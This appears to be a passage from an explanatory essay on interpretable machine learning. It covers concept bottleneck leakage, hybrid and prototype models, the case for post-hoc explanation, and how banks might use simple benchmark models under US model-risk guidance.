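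Concept whitening, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the axes of a hidden layer. Whitening centres the activations and rescales them along their principal components, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Because no direction then stands out by its variance, the method can rotate the axes until they line up with examples of named concepts. Wang and colleagues object that people may not know every relevant concept, and the method can't discover the ones they leave out.

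The estimates in a concept bottleneck can also contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, but the network always gives one a score of 0.95 for "black wings" and the other 0.85. Both scores mean yes, yet the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's estimate and Y the label, leakage about the label means that

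I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information. In the example, the true value provides 0 bits about which of the two species it is, and the estimate provides 1 bit.

Rounding every concept estimate to yes or no prevents leakage, but can reduce accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that newer concept bottleneck models, which describe each concept by a list of numbers, may be even less interpretable because they leak more information.

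Even meaningless concepts can give high accuracy. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using d features, it can probably also separate them using a number of random "concepts" proportional to d. Similarly, PCANet was as accurate on MNIST with random filters as with principal components. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model classifies well because of its named concepts.

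Low leakage doesn't show this either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports leakage about the label of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest design. Another design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label directly from the image without using its concepts.

### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list leaves out scales. In a bird-recognition test with only 22 concepts, a model with very little leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with the same concepts and 500 unnamed features reached 73.3% and recognised the concepts almost as well.

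The hybrid needed special training to keep using its concepts. This training gave it the correct concept values and penalised it if it still predicted the wrong species. After this training, correcting the hybrid's concepts improved its predictions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the hybrid's five most important inputs with those of the low-leakage model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the low-leakage model and 2.0 for a hybrid without the special training.

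This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its named concepts in a sensible way, but not that they account for most of its predictions. The comparison covers only five of 522 inputs, and many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. *CI-CBM* (2026) describes a concept model with a dense final layer in which the leading concepts each contributed little to the prediction and the rest together contributed more. Making the layer sparse also made the model slightly more accurate.

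Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the hybrid's explanations are partial, but considers them more useful than those of a much less accurate model. That view is reasonable for a user who wants to correct wrong concepts. Partial explanations are less helpful to someone who must rule out a particular influence, such as race in a parole decision, because the unnamed features might contain it.

Prototypes have a different weakness. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, that found a gap between the similarities a network computes and the similarities people see. A patch that the network treats as a close match may therefore not look like one to a person. In PIP-Net, a later prototype model, some features respond almost entirely to one class, so using them as explanations is circular, like saying that a bird is a goldfinch because it activates the goldfinch feature.

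### Why explain existing models?

The main advantage of post-hoc explanation is that it applies to the models people actually use. Lipton notes that it also doesn't sacrifice accuracy. An interpretable replacement is a different model, so understanding it doesn't explain why the original made a particular decision.

Lipton also warned that insisting on transparency could exclude models that perform better than people on complex tasks. Doctors might trust a simple model sooner, for example, but patients might benefit more from a more accurate one. We also accept explanations from people without knowing how their brains reached a decision. But Lipton acknowledged that people sometimes give respectable reasons for decisions they made out of prejudice. A program that learns to produce explanations people like could mislead us in the same way.

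Post-hoc methods can still find real faults. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A saliency map that highlights a printed word is useful if it passes the appropriate tests, even though it doesn't explain the whole network.

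Interpretable designs also depend on methods for explaining a model afterwards. QPM uses five features to recognize a Doberman, but people have to look at example images and activation maps to find out what those features respond to, just as they would for a neuron in an ordinary network.

### Benchmark models in banks

Shen wanted a simple benchmark that banks could use to check deep networks, and cited SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, as *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. It was published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

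The new guidance still covers validation, including whether a model is conceptually sound and how its predictions compare with actual outcomes. But it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, and the regulators planned to ask for comments on those separately. A network that only predicts a bond price or a label appears to fall within the guidance's definition of a model.

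A bank can use a benchmark to see how many errors the complex model avoids. On MNIST, it avoids 203 of the 388 errors that Shen's full classifier makes. Whether that justifies the extra risk depends on what an error costs, and the bank can work this out without knowing how either model reaches its answers.

The bank can also send cases to a person when the two models disagree. Checking these disagreements would catch all 185 of the network's errors if Shen's classifier never fails on the same images, and none if it gives the same wrong label every time. The bank would need to measure how many errors the models share before relying on such a system.

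If a second model produced a very different price for Shen's municipal bond, that would be a good reason to check before selling, though it would not show which price was right.

Rudin proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Both proposals depend on a serious search for the best interpretable model, because a weak benchmark makes the black box look more necessary than it is. Shen's benchmark could be stronger even on MNIST, where the older quadratic classifier on 40 principal components makes 58 fewer errors.
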